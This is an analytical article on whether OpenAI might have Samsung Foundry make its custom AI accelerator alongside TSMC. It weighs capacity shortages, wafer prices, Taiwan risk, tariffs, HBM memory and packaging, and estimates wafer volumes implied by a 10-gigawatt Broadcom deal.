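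Tesla, Taylor's main customer, has a $16.5 billion contract for AI6 that runs to the end of 2033. When the contract became public, Musk wrote that this amount was a minimum and that actual output would probably be several times higher. At $20,000 a wafer, $16.5 billion would buy 825,000 wafers, or about 11,500 a month if Samsung delivered them evenly from 2028 to 2033. That is less than a quarter of the 50,000 a month Samsung hopes for. If Taylor really is full, Tesla must be planning to buy much more than the minimum, other customers must have reserved a lot of capacity, or the factory's initial capacity must be much smaller than 50,000 wafers a month.

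Tom's Hardware reports that AI6 has also slipped by around six months because an engineering run on Samsung's 2nm line was delayed, which pushes volume production towards late 2027. The Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) still forecast production within 2027.

The reported order from OpenAI's rival Anthropic is much less certain. *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) relays a story in the Korean publication NewsWorks that quoted unnamed industry sources. In May, Anthropic had listed Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as infrastructure partners. The sources reasoned that Samsung was likely to win processor orders because it was the only one of the three with a foundry that could make them. One insider said Samsung's foundry had decided to produce Anthropic's chips.

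The insider may be right, but the list of partners is weak evidence. All three companies sell memory, and Anthropic needs a lot of it, which is enough to explain why they are on the list. Much of the press drew the same weak inference about OpenAI two months later.

Samsung's claim that its order book is growing is better supported. It expected to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025. *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that some are for companies that run the largest data centres. But each project is one chip design, and Samsung hasn't said how many wafers the new projects will need. Samsung expects AI and other high-performance computing to provide more than half of the foundry's revenue in 2027. According to EconoTimes, the share was above 30 per cent in 2026 and below 20 per cent in 2025.

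Many other companies have reportedly shown an interest:

- Google was evaluating Samsung for its next Axion processors, due around 2028, and for parts of its tenth-generation TPU, according to press reports that TrendForce collected in June 2026.
- Amazon and Google were both considering Samsung as a manufacturer in December, as Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, reported.
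- AMD was discussing 2nm orders, according to EconoTimes.
- Several Chinese carmakers, including BYD, were in talks about chips for self-driving cars.

None of these is a confirmed order, and a company unhappy with TSMC's prices has good reason to let such talks become public. But if even a few of them go ahead, OpenAI will be competing with richer customers for wafers.

The news about Broadcom bears more directly on OpenAI, because Broadcom turned OpenAI's first chip into a layout. In October 고 reported that Samsung and Broadcom had a strategic agreement. In *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, Liang (2026) writes that potential 2nm orders from Broadcom depend on Taylor achieving competitive yields and stable output. If Broadcom develops its network links and other blocks for Samsung's 2nm node, OpenAI could use them without paying for all of that work itself. That would remove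 one of the main obstacles to Samsung making an OpenAI processor. However, Broadcom's orders could easily be for one of its other custom-chip customers.

A few hours after Kim's remarks, Hsiao (2026) argued in the DIGITIMES article *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* that the news mattered more as a sign of where Samsung's advanced wafers were going than as another name on its customer list. The article's full headline described the foundry as "running out of capacity".

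OpenAI could already be one of the customers that have booked Taylor's capacity. If it isn't, it would have to wait for Samsung to add 2nm lines or for another customer to give up its place. Tesla's delay may free some wafers in 2027, but OpenAI could use them only if it had a finished layout for Samsung's process by then.

### Memory, processor and package from one company

Samsung offers the processor, HBM and packaging together, which it calls a turnkey service. TSMC's customers have to buy their HBM elsewhere and have it delivered in time for packaging.

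Samsung has two main ways of placing a processor and HBM side by side. I-Cube S puts them on a single large piece of silicon that carries the fine wiring. I-Cube E uses small silicon bridges under the edges of the dies, with cheaper material elsewhere. Another technology, X-Cube, stacks one die on top of another. Jalapeño would need a large package by any of these methods, because its compute die, six HBM stacks and input/output die cover about twice the reticle limit. A single base for them would be too large for one exposure. The Texas plan includes an advanced packaging plant, which would let customers have their chips both made and packaged there.

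Using one company should save time. In 2024 Samsung said its combined service could cut the time from design to finished AI chip by about 20 per cent. The engineers who design the base die can work with those who design the processor, and a customer whose package fails doesn't have to find out which of three suppliers is to blame. Samsung also plans a 2nm base die for HBM5, the generation after next, according to EconoTimes. That die could hold more of a customer's own circuits, leaving more room on the processor.

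There is little public evidence that large accelerator makers want this. In July 2024 Samsung announced that Japan's Preferred Networks would use Samsung's 2nm process and I-Cube S together for an AI accelerator, but Preferred Networks is a small customer compared with OpenAI. SamMobile (2026) reports that Samsung already makes the latest processors from Groq, an Nvidia-backed designer of inference chips. Groq's designs have traditionally kept a model's weights in on-chip memory, so they are a weak test of Samsung's ability to package HBM.

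OpenAI would also depend heavily on one supplier. If Samsung's 2nm line ran late, the memory and packaging OpenAI had reserved there could sit unused, and using them with a TSMC processor would require a separate package design. A more cautious customer could buy packaging alone, in which case Samsung might assemble TSMC-made dies with its own HBM. TSMC would have little reason to object, since its chief executive has already welcomed Intel's packaging as a way to sell more wafers. Kim could reasonably have described this arrangement as joint production too, although there are no reports that the companies have discussed it.

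### Is Samsung a credible supplier?

Samsung's position was much better in December 2026 than a year earlier. It had two generations of 2nm in production, and the Taylor factory had equipment and customers. The foundry had also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Samsung can also cover the foundry's losses while it improves yields. Analysts estimated that the foundry and System LSI were still losing money in the third quarter of 2026, but the whole semiconductor division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won. EconoTimes reports that Samsung expects steady profits from the foundry only in 2028. An independent foundry with the same losses might have to cut its investment long before then.

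The case against Samsung rests mainly on its record. Nvidia moved its next graphics chips to TSMC after the 8nm generation. In 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that AMD had decided against mass production on Samsung's 4nm process because of doubts about its stability. Sohail argues in *Samsung Only Being Seen As A Backup Option For TSMC* that companies such as Tesla and Qualcomm want Samsung only as a second source, and that Samsung still has to prove it can produce large volumes at stable yields. TSMC's foundry revenue is about eleven times Samsung's, so it learns from many more wafers.

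OpenAI may only want a backup, so Sohail's argument doesn't rule Samsung out. A stronger objection is that Samsung has no large 2nm chip in volume production. Its phone processors show that its 2nm transistors work, and its old 8nm graphics chips show that it can make big dies, but no product has yet shown that it can make a big die at 2nm. An accelerator like Jalapeño would also need six stacks of HBM4 in the same package.

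Samsung would be a risky choice as the only foundry for Gen 2 because OpenAI would have to commit to a layout around the end of 2026, before Taylor had produced its first finished wafers. Using Samsung for Gen 3 would be more reasonable because OpenAI could first see how AI5 turns out. Samsung and TSMC are both making AI5, which is about half the reticle limit, so Tesla will be able to compare the two foundries' yields on nearly the same design. Tesla may never publish the comparison, but its later orders should give some idea of the result.

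## Why OpenAI might want a manufacturer besides TSMC

OpenAI has never said publicly that it wants a second manufacturer for its processors. The closest it has come is Harrison Kim's remark in Seoul about "joint production and research" with Samsung on its next-generation chips, but he did not explain what Samsung would make or why OpenAI wanted its help. In Yang's report, the only reason he gave for working with Korean chip suppliers was that demand for memory would keep growing. That is a reason to buy memory from Samsung, which OpenAI could do while TSMC kept making every processor. Outsiders have suggested other possible motives, which are that TSMC can't make enough chips, that it charges too much, and that most of its factories are in Taiwan.

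### Scarcity at TSMC

Tom's Hardware inferred that OpenAI must need very large volumes of chips, on the assumption that TSMC's supply is limited. If TSMC could make all the chips OpenAI wanted, OpenAI would have little reason to pay for a second layout.

TSMC is short of capacity. In January 2026 its management said that TSMC's wafer supply, not electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to the summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. On TSMC's July call, an analyst said investors assumed that demand for 3nm and newer nodes exceeded TSMC's supply by 30 to 50 per cent, and asked whether the true figure was higher. C.C. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big". If demand were 50 per cent above supply, the average customer would get two-thirds of what it wanted. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that in October Wei still called the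 gap large and couldn't say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded.

The shortage is clearing slowly because a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. Most of the 3nm wafers TSMC can sell in 2027 will probably come from lines it planned when OpenAI had barely begun to design a chip. TSMC also used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached the planned size. Wei explained in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had abandoned this practice for 3nm, and it announced three more factories for the node. By October it had added a fourth and brought the Arizona date forward slightly, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

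| New 3nm factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5nm equipment to 3nm work, and it expects its annual 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

Many other companies want the same wafers. Jalapeño's compute die and Nvidia's Rubin processors both use the 3nm family, so TrendForce expects OpenAI to compete with Nvidia for wafers, memory and packaging for the foreseeable future. Phone chips and some of the base dies under HBM stacks also use 3nm. Demand for ordinary processors has added to the competition for capacity, because AI agents need a lot of conventional computing alongside the accelerators. Wei said in July that nearly all designers of these processors were TSMC customers,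 and that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply among the different kinds of chip.

### How TSMC shares out its wafers

Customers tell TSMC years ahead what they expect to need, and TSMC checks the total against its own estimate of the market. Wei joked in July that every customer told the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." If three companies each sincerely expect to win half of the same market, their forecasts add up to one and a half times that market. TSMC would lose a great deal of money if it built for all three.

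TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage, according to Wei. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites. These checks could hurt OpenAI, because Hock Tan of Broadcom has already questioned whether customers' data centres will be ready in 2027.

In April Wei said that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Even if that is true, a new customer starts at a disadvantage. Apple and Nvidia, TSMC's two largest customers, have bought from it for many years, so TSMC can compare their past forecasts with what they eventually ordered. They can also commit to several generations at once, and Apple has often taken much of the early output of a new node. OpenAI has only one chip and no track record, so TSMC would discount its forecasts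 more heavily even if it applied the same rules to every customer.

Broadcom's involvement makes OpenAI's priority at TSMC harder to judge. In custom-chip projects, Broadcom normally orders the wafers and sells finished chips to its customer, so OpenAI probably relies on Broadcom's allocation instead of having its own. Broadcom is one of TSMC's biggest customers, so OpenAI should get more capacity through it than it could alone. But when Broadcom doesn't have enough capacity, OpenAI competes with Broadcom's other clients, including Google, whose accelerators Anthropic also uses. Tesla reportedly had the same problem as a client of GUC.

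Some customers have begun to look for alternatives to TSMC. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip-factory project called Terafab. In April, an analyst suggested to Wei that customers were leaving mostly because TSMC's factories were full. Wei didn't dispute this and answered that factories take time to build.

For OpenAI, though, the evidence of a wafer shortage is weak. Tan said in September that Broadcom could ship significantly more in 2027 than it had forecast, and the obstacles he and analysts discussed were data centres and memory. If Tan was right, a shortage of TSMC wafers won't limit OpenAI in 2027. Samsung couldn't relieve a shortage that year anyway, because a new layout takes a year or more to prepare and qualify. A Samsung-made processor would more likely arrive in 2028 or later, when all four factories in the table should be running.

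OpenAI may still want a hedge against shortages in those later years. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 and says he can't predict whether supply will catch up. If OpenAI is choosing a foundry for Gen 3 in late 2026, it faces the same uncertainty, and Samsung's production lines could be useful even if Jalapeño is never in short supply.

Packaging is a separate bottleneck. TSMC's advanced packaging lines are full, and Wei said in July that even chip-testing machines were scarce. But OpenAI could ease the packaging shortage by having another company package dies made by TSMC, which says it already works with outside assembly firms. The shortage is therefore a reason to add a second packager, which would cost OpenAI much less than adding a second foundry.

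### Price

Neither foundry publishes its prices. Press reports in 2025 put TSMC's price for a 2nm wafer at about $30,000 and said Samsung had cut its own to about $20,000 to attract customers. Samsung has been raising its foundry prices since, so the difference may now be smaller. Wei said in October that TSMC's prices vary with the technology and where the chips are made, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026).

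TSMC could certainly afford to charge less. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the wafers, was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. At that average, a $30,000 wafer would cost it about $9,700 to make. (A 2nm wafer costs more than that, since TSMC says the new node is pulling its average margin down.)

At $30,000 for a TSMC wafer with 45 usable dies, each die costs $667. A $20,000 Samsung wafer would have to yield at least 30 usable dies to match that cost. Even if it yielded 45, OpenAI would save only $222 per die.

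That saving matters little to OpenAI, which Shan and colleagues describe as limited by electricity, not budget. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000, including its share of the building and equipment. If Samsung's version did 1 per cent less work with the same electricity, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of $300 on each one, more than it had saved.

OpenAI has not complained publicly about TSMC's prices. It might also see little of any discount at first, because Broadcom probably pays the foundry and would have to pass the saving on.

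### Would a threat to leave work?

OpenAI could use talks with Samsung to get better treatment from TSMC, even if it never intends to place an order. This would fit Kim's mention of "in-depth discussions" with no order to announce.

But in a shortage, TSMC loses very little when one customer leaves. Suppose OpenAI withdrew an order for 1,000 wafers at $30,000 each. If TSMC's production lines were half empty, it would lose about $20 million of gross profit at its average margin. If other customers were waiting, it could sell them the wafers at the same price.

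The threat is also weaker because OpenAI can't quickly move a chip that is already in production, and TSMC knows this. Since OpenAI must already have chosen a foundry for Gen 2, it can credibly threaten to move only Gen 3. It could strengthen that threat cheaply by paying for a few test circuits on a Samsung wafer, which would show that it was serious and leave it better prepared if TSMC refused to give way.

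Nvidia's experience suggests that threatening to switch to Samsung often fails to get a lower price from TSMC. Nvidia put its graphics chips on Samsung's 8nm node in 2020. Taiwanese press reports said it had first tried to use Samsung's offer to bargain with TSMC, which reportedly didn't yield. Nvidia still returned to TSMC for the next generation.

OpenAI might have more success asking for capacity instead of a discount. In April Wei told an analyst that TSMC planned its factories around customers' demand, not in response to competitors. In July he said that TSMC considered the competition "every time", and in October that it did not want to leave business to others. An analyst had also asked about Nvidia's LPU, an inference chip that Samsung makes and that Nvidia acquired with Groq's technology. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation. TSMC evidently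 tries to win back chips that have gone to Samsung, and a promise of wafers for Gen 3 would be worth more to OpenAI than a few hundred dollars off each die.

TSMC has still taken a harder tone. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources thought the most important message of the company's October results was how openly it asserted its bargaining power. In talks about using Terafab's capacity, for example, Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate the factory.

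So far TSMC has used that power moderately. Wei said in July that he didn't want to squeeze customers out of their markets with sudden fourfold or fivefold price rises, though he said he was jealous of memory companies' gross margins of 86 per cent. Samsung is one of those companies, so if OpenAI moved its processors there to escape an expensive supplier, it would give more business to a company that has profited far more aggressively from a shortage.

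### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or war could stop shipments for months or years. Smaller shocks could also interrupt them, since Taiwan has frequent earthquakes and imports nearly all its fuel. During the Middle East conflict in the spring of 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, reassured investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May. He also said TSMC had helium in stock and several suppliers, and expected no disruption in the near term.

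Using Samsung would remove only part of the danger of depending on Taiwan. Samsung's Korean foundries are within about 120 kilometres of the border with North Korea, and South Korea also imports its gas. OpenAI already depends on South Korea for memory, if the reports about Jalapeño are right. An accelerator with a TSMC processor and Samsung memory depends on production in both countries. If Samsung made the processor and the package as well, OpenAI would no longer need Taiwan, but a disruption in South Korea would then stop production of the processor, package and memory.

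OpenAI could also reduce its exposure to Taiwan without leaving TSMC. TSMC's second factory in Arizona will make 3nm chips, and moving a design there from Tainan should take a customer far less work than porting it to Samsung, because both TSMC sites use the same technology. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing its planned total there to $265 billion. The new money will pay for several factories at 2nm and below, and for advanced packaging. TSMC has said that a significant share of its 2nm capacity will eventually be in the United States. In October Wei said a team had gone to Texas to assess possible sites.

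These factories would be imperfect insurance. TSMC's newest node goes to Taiwan first and Arizona later, because the engineers who develop it need to be near the production line. American wafers also cost more to make. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years, and it will try to recover some of that from customers. Until the Arizona packaging plants open, many dies made there will still have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. And a crisis that cut Taiwan off would deprive Arizona of engineers and technical support from TSMC's headquarters.

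Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, similarly depends on South Korea. But Samsung plans to start production there with 2nm chips in 2027, while TSMC's next Arizona factory will start with 3nm. If Samsung keeps to its schedule, an American customer that wanted domestic 2nm chips as early as possible would have a reason to choose Taylor. OpenAI hasn't said it is looking for such chips.

### Tariffs

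American tariffs could in principle push OpenAI towards Taylor. In January 2026 the United States put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI processors, but exempted chips bound for American data centres. Jalapeño would normally qualify for such an exemption. The White House said at the time that it might later impose a broader semiconductor tariff and offer relief to companies that invested in American production.

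The risk to OpenAI is therefore that the exemption disappears or shrinks before its later chips ship. A 25 per cent duty on an imported accelerator valued at $20,000 would be $5,000. That is enough to influence where a company makes its chips, unlike the difference between two foundries' wafer prices.

A tariff on imported chips favours factories in Texas and Arizona over those in Taiwan and South Korea, but gives Samsung no particular advantage over TSMC. A trade agreement that Washington and Taipei announced in January 2026 would let Taiwanese companies import chips without the special semiconductor duties, up to a quantity linked to the capacity they were building in the United States. TSMC has far more American capacity under construction than any other foreign chipmaker. The United States had already promised South Korea terms no worse than those of a comparable chip exporter, which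 most observers took to mean Taiwan.

Tariffs would favour Samsung only if it could make and package a whole accelerator in Taylor before TSMC could do so in Arizona, or if Washington later gave South Korea better terms. Either could happen, but OpenAI would have to choose a foundry for Gen 3 well before it knew the tariff rates that would apply to the finished chips. A prudent buyer would therefore probably want American production from either company, rather than commit a chip layout to one foundry because of its home country's tariff rate.

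### Memory

Of these motives, only memory has support from OpenAI itself. In October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix that projected demand equal to 900,000 wafers a month, by press estimates about 40 per cent of the world's DRAM output at the time. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and manufacturers stack DRAM dies to make HBM. OpenAI was never likely to place a firm order for the full amount all at once.

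An accelerator uses far more memory silicon than processor silicon. If Jalapeño's six stacks of HBM4 have 12 layers each, they contain 72 memory dies. Suppose each die covers 120 square millimetres. About 530 would fit on a wafer, and if two-thirds ended up in working stacks, the memory for one accelerator would take about a fifth of a wafer. If a processor wafer yields 45 usable dies, then on these assumptions each accelerator needs about nine times as much wafer area for memory as for its main die.

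Even Nvidia has had to adapt to the shortage. With Samsung, SK hynix and Micron committed through 2027, it has reportedly tested versions of its coming Rubin Ultra processor with as little as 192 gigabytes of HBM, according to TrendForce. If the market's largest buyer is considering less memory, a newcomer has reason to worry about getting enough. An industry source told Jie that buyers have less flexibility in a shortage and that long-term relationships with Samsung and SK hynix matter more.

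Reports that Samsung supplies Jalapeño's HBM4 are plausible but unconfirmed. In August, TrendForce cited Economy Tribune and TokenPost, which said only that Samsung was believed to be the supplier. No competing report names SK hynix or Micron as the supplier.

### Could a foundry order secure memory?

Some of the speculation about Samsung involves a trade in which OpenAI gives the foundry a processor order and moves up the queue for HBM. Samsung could offer this because it owns both a foundry and a memory business. Its foundry was still losing money in 2026 while memory made enormous profits, so a foundry order might have been worth more to Samsung than another memory customer. For OpenAI, a second processor layout could be worth paying for if it secured memory that the company couldn't get any other way.

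There is no public evidence that Samsung has proposed such a trade to OpenAI, and several facts count against it. The letters of intent for Stargate came with no known processor order. SK hynix signed one too, although it has no foundry that could make an advanced accelerator. If Samsung supplies Jalapeño's HBM4, it agreed to provide memory for a processor made by TSMC. Nvidia and AMD have also bought Samsung's HBM for processors made by TSMC.

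Samsung also needs foundry customers less than it used to. It expects demand for its advanced nodes to exceed capacity in 2027, so it has less reason to offer scarce memory in exchange for processor orders. It could instead make processor orders a condition of supplying memory, but memory buyers would resent that and could take their long-term business to SK hynix or Micron.

Relying on a single supplier for both the processor and its memory would carry its own risk, because in a shortage OpenAI will want HBM from any company that has some to sell. Samsung could in principle package a rival's memory with a processor from its own foundry, but a customer that had chosen Samsung for its combined service would find this awkward to arrange.

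OpenAI could secure memory more directly by signing a binding contract and paying part of the price in advance. In October 2026 Samsung was negotiating long-term memory contracts with ten more customers. Such a contract would require OpenAI to commit money years before the chips earned anything, and Jie writes that Altman's other difficulty on his visit to Seoul was raising money for infrastructure. A foundry order wouldn't avoid the expense, since Samsung would expect a commitment for the wafers too.

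A combined deal would not bring OpenAI more HBM in 2027, because Samsung has already sold that year's supply. It could matter for 2028 and later, when OpenAI may need memory for Gen 2 and Gen 3 and some of Samsung's output is still open to negotiation.

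## Whether a second foundry implies very large volumes

On the day of Kim's remarks, Tom's Hardware wrote that buying accelerators from both TSMC and Samsung Foundry "suggests massive volume requirements" at OpenAI. The article gave no numbers and left most of the reasoning to the reader. The argument needs three premises:

1. Samsung will fabricate an OpenAI accelerator.
2. TSMC will keep fabricating OpenAI accelerators at the same time.
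3. A company pays for two foundries only when one can't supply enough chips.

If all three are true, OpenAI wants more chips than it can get from TSMC. OpenAI's needs might be so large that they strain TSMC's factories, or they might be moderate and still exceed the share TSMC is willing to give it. The volume is "massive" only in the first case.

### Do the premises hold?

Nobody has confirmed that Samsung will fabricate an OpenAI processor. The Korean outlet MS TODAY, cited by TrendForce, warns that it is too early to treat the cooperation as an order, because the companies haven't disclosed a manufacturer, a node or a production volume.

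TSMC will almost certainly keep making Jalapeño through 2027. Whether OpenAI will use TSMC alongside Samsung for later chips is a guess. If Samsung alone made Gen 3, OpenAI would buy from both foundries only while it replaced the older chips, and that overlap would not be evidence of how many chips it needed.

A company may use two foundries even when one could supply all the chips it needs. Mobilint, a small Korean chip company, places different chips with Samsung and TSMC, and it isn't thought to need enormous numbers of either. A customer may also want a backup supplier or a better bargaining position, and either motive could lead OpenAI to Samsung at almost any volume. In Engadget's *OpenAI's recent chip deals heap more pressure on TSMC*, a commentator named Burr explains OpenAI's deals with several chip designers by saying "Nobody wants a single supplier", then adds that TSMC probably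 makes all of their chips anyway. Forkast similarly interprets the Samsung news as an attempt to depend less on TSMC and Nvidia.

The rule works better for dual-sourcing, as with Tesla's AI5, because a second design is expensive. But on the earlier illustrative figures, a buyer short of accelerators might accept that cost for as few as 100,000 chips. That many Jalapeños would draw about 125 megawatts. Broadcom already expects OpenAI to deploy ten times that capacity in 2027, so we might learn nothing new about volume even from a confirmed case of dual-sourcing.

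Some invented percentages show how weak the evidence is. Suppose OpenAI's needs are equally likely to be very large or moderate, and that 30 per cent of companies with very large needs use two foundries, compared with 15 per cent of companies with moderate needs. Learning that OpenAI uses two foundries would raise the chance that its needs are very large from 50 to 67 per cent. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that Kim was talking about a Samsung-made processor, his remark would raise the chance of very large needs to about 55 per cent.

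### From gigawatts to wafers

The 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom gives a more direct estimate of OpenAI's needs. The agreement covers more than one generation of chips, but Jalapeño is the only one with published specifications, so the calculation treats all 10 gigawatts as Jalapeño systems.

Jalapeño's pair of racks draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Ten gigawatts divided by 1.25 kilowatts is 8 million chips.

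A wafer holds about 60 dies of Jalapeño's size. If 70 per cent are usable, each wafer provides 42 chips, and OpenAI needs about 190,000 wafers. Spread evenly over the three years from 2027 to 2029, that is about 5,300 a month.

OpenAI hasn't published its yield, and production won't run at a constant rate. The 10 gigawatts also may or may not include cooling and electrical losses in the data centre. The table shows the results under different assumptions about these factors and compares each with 180,000 wafers a month, TSMC's reported target for 3nm capacity at the end of 2026.

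| Assumptions | Chips | Wafers | Wafers a month | Share of 180,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 usable dies per wafer, three years, no facility overhead | 8.0 million | 190,000 | 5,300 | 2.9% |
| 54 usable dies per wafer | 8.0 million | 148,000 | 4,100 | 2.3% |
| 20 usable dies per wafer | 8.0 million | 400,000 | 11,100 | 6.2% |
| All chips made within two years | 8.0 million | 190,000 | 7,900 | 4.4% |
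| 10 gigawatts include overhead equal to 30% of the racks' power | 6.2 million | 147,000 | 4,100 | 2.3% |
| 20 usable dies per wafer and two years | 8.0 million | 400,000 | 16,700 | 9.3% |

Smaller adjustments hardly change the result. Shan and colleagues report that the rack of ordinary processors draws 31 kilowatts in normal operation but has a 50-kilowatt supply. An operator that reserved the full 50 kilowatts would fit about 7.1 million chips into 10 gigawatts instead of 8 million. The separate input/output die would add about 14,000 wafers, or 7 per cent, if it covers 100 square millimetres and 90 per cent of the dies are usable. OpenAI would also need some spare chips to replace those that fail.

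SemiAnalysis's near-term target for Jalapeño is much smaller, at 100 megawatts, or 80,000 chips and about 1,900 wafers. The 1.3 gigawatts that Broadcom expects in 2027 would need about 1.04 million chips and 25,000 wafers, an average of 2,100 wafers a month. Most of the output is due near the end of the year, so the busiest months would need more. If half of the wafers came in one quarter, that quarter would need about 4,100 a month.

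### How much of TSMC's output is that?

The target of 180,000 wafers a month comes from TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026), which cites supply-chain sources who thought TSMC might reach it early. Two months earlier, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put second-quarter 3nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000.

An estimate from TSMC's accounts supports these numbers, which are not TSMC's own. The research group Epoch AI divides TSMC's 3nm revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer. Its *Methodology* gives about 400,000 wafers for the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month, and compares this with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000 for the quarter. Growth from 133,000 to around 170,000 a month by mid-2026 is plausible. Even if capacity were only 120,000 a month, OpenAI's 5,300 wafers would be 4.4 per cent of it.

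At the targeted rate, TSMC's 3nm lines could process all the compute dies for 10 gigawatts in about 32 days, and those for 100 megawatts in about eight hours. A later chip might use the 2nm node, for which TechNode reports a capacity of nearly 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The same 5,300 wafers would be a little over 5 per cent of that capacity.

OpenAI's published plans are much too small to use up TSMC's capacity. They are also small next to the shortage, which would remain even if OpenAI cancelled them all. If the 30 to 50 per cent gap that an analyst suggested in July applied to 3nm alone, customers would want 54,000 to 90,000 more wafers a month than TSMC could make.

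### Packaging

Packaging is a tighter limit. TSMC measures its CoWoS capacity in wafers too, because it assembles the packages on discs of the same size. Jalapeño's package needs a base of perhaps 2,000 square millimetres to hold the processor, the memory and the input/output die. About 20 of those would fit on a wafer, so 8 million chips would need 400,000 packaging wafers, or 11,100 a month over three years. A base 50% larger would roughly double the number of wafers needed, because larger rectangles leave more of a round wafer unused.

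Epoch AI assumes that TSMC's packaging capacity will be 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026 and about 170,000 for 2027. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reports market talk of 200,000 or more for 2027, although new equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. OpenAI's 11,100 would be 5.5 to 6.5 per cent of the two 2027 figures, about twice its share of 3nm wafers.

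Demand is growing faster than any of these expansions. 华尔街见闻 reports that Morgan Stanley expects the industry's major customers to need 1.38 million packaging wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027. The same article includes another estimate of a shortage of about 700,000 wafers in 2027. TSMC is considering raising its CoWoS prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

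OpenAI could relieve this shortage without a second foundry by using packaging firms other than TSMC. 华尔街见闻 expects those firms to have CoWoS-type capacity of 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027.

### Memory

At six HBM4 stacks per chip, 8 million chips need 48 million stacks. Each stack has 12 layers, so that is 576 million memory dies. If each wafer holds 530 dies and two-thirds of them end up in working stacks, as assumed earlier, this requires about 1.6 million memory wafers, or 45,000 a month for three years.

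That is still only 5 per cent of the 900,000 wafers a month in the letters of intent for Stargate. If all those wafers went into Jalapeño packages, they would supply 4.4 million accelerators a month, enough for 5.5 gigawatts. OpenAI has announced nothing close to that for its own chips. The 900,000-wafer target must have covered other uses, such as memory for ordinary servers and for accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, and it may have been too ambitious. It therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI plans to make its own processors in vast numbers.

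The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 to compare the three components. It shows the share of that year's supply that an average year of the 10-gigawatt programme, about 2.7 million chips, would have used. The memory row assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte, and a higher price would increase OpenAI's share.

| Component | Needed in an average year | Supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm wafers at TSMC | 63,000 | 1.28 million | 5% |
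| Packaging wafers | 133,000 | about 600,000 | 22% |
| HBM | $9.3 billion | $35 billion | 27% |

Supply of all three is growing, so the shares in 2028 should be smaller. The ranking of the shares is more reliable than their size, and it is consistent with industry data for 2025. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12 per cent of its wafers at 3nm to 5nm. It also found that by the end of 2025, memory made up 63 per cent of the component cost of those four companies' chips, and processor dies 13 to 14 per cent.

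This weakens the argument that a second foundry implies very large volumes. If OpenAI needed more accelerators than its suppliers could provide, it would probably run short of memory and packaging first. A second foundry would increase the supply of processors, the component OpenAI was least likely to lack.

Wafer supply is becoming a tighter limit, though. The bank UBS, cited by 华尔街见闻, expects AI products for data centres to account for 72 per cent of demand for TSMC's 3nm node in 2027, up from 35 per cent in 2026, and forecasts utilisation of about 109 per cent. TSMC could then give one customer more wafers only by giving another fewer, so even a small buyer could run short.

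### Total volume or a share of scarce capacity?

OpenAI's share of TSMC's output therefore explains a second foundry better than OpenAI's total volume does. Supply-chain sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). UBS expects Nvidia to take 30 per cent of 3nm capacity in 2027 and Broadcom 16 per cent. If capacity is 180,000 wafers a month, Broadcom would get about 28,800, and OpenAI's average of 5,300 would be 18 per cent of that. OpenAI probably depends on Broadcom's allocation, so Broadcom could find it hard to meet a request that is small relative to TSMC's capacity.

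A modest shortage would be enough to justify a second foundry. If OpenAI asked for 5,300 wafers a month and got two-thirds of them, it would be short of about 2.7 million chips over three years. A $500 million port to Samsung would cost less than $200 for each of those chips. If Samsung got only 20 usable dies from each wafer, it would have to supply about 3,700 wafers a month, or 7 per cent of the 50,000 it eventually wants to process in Texas.

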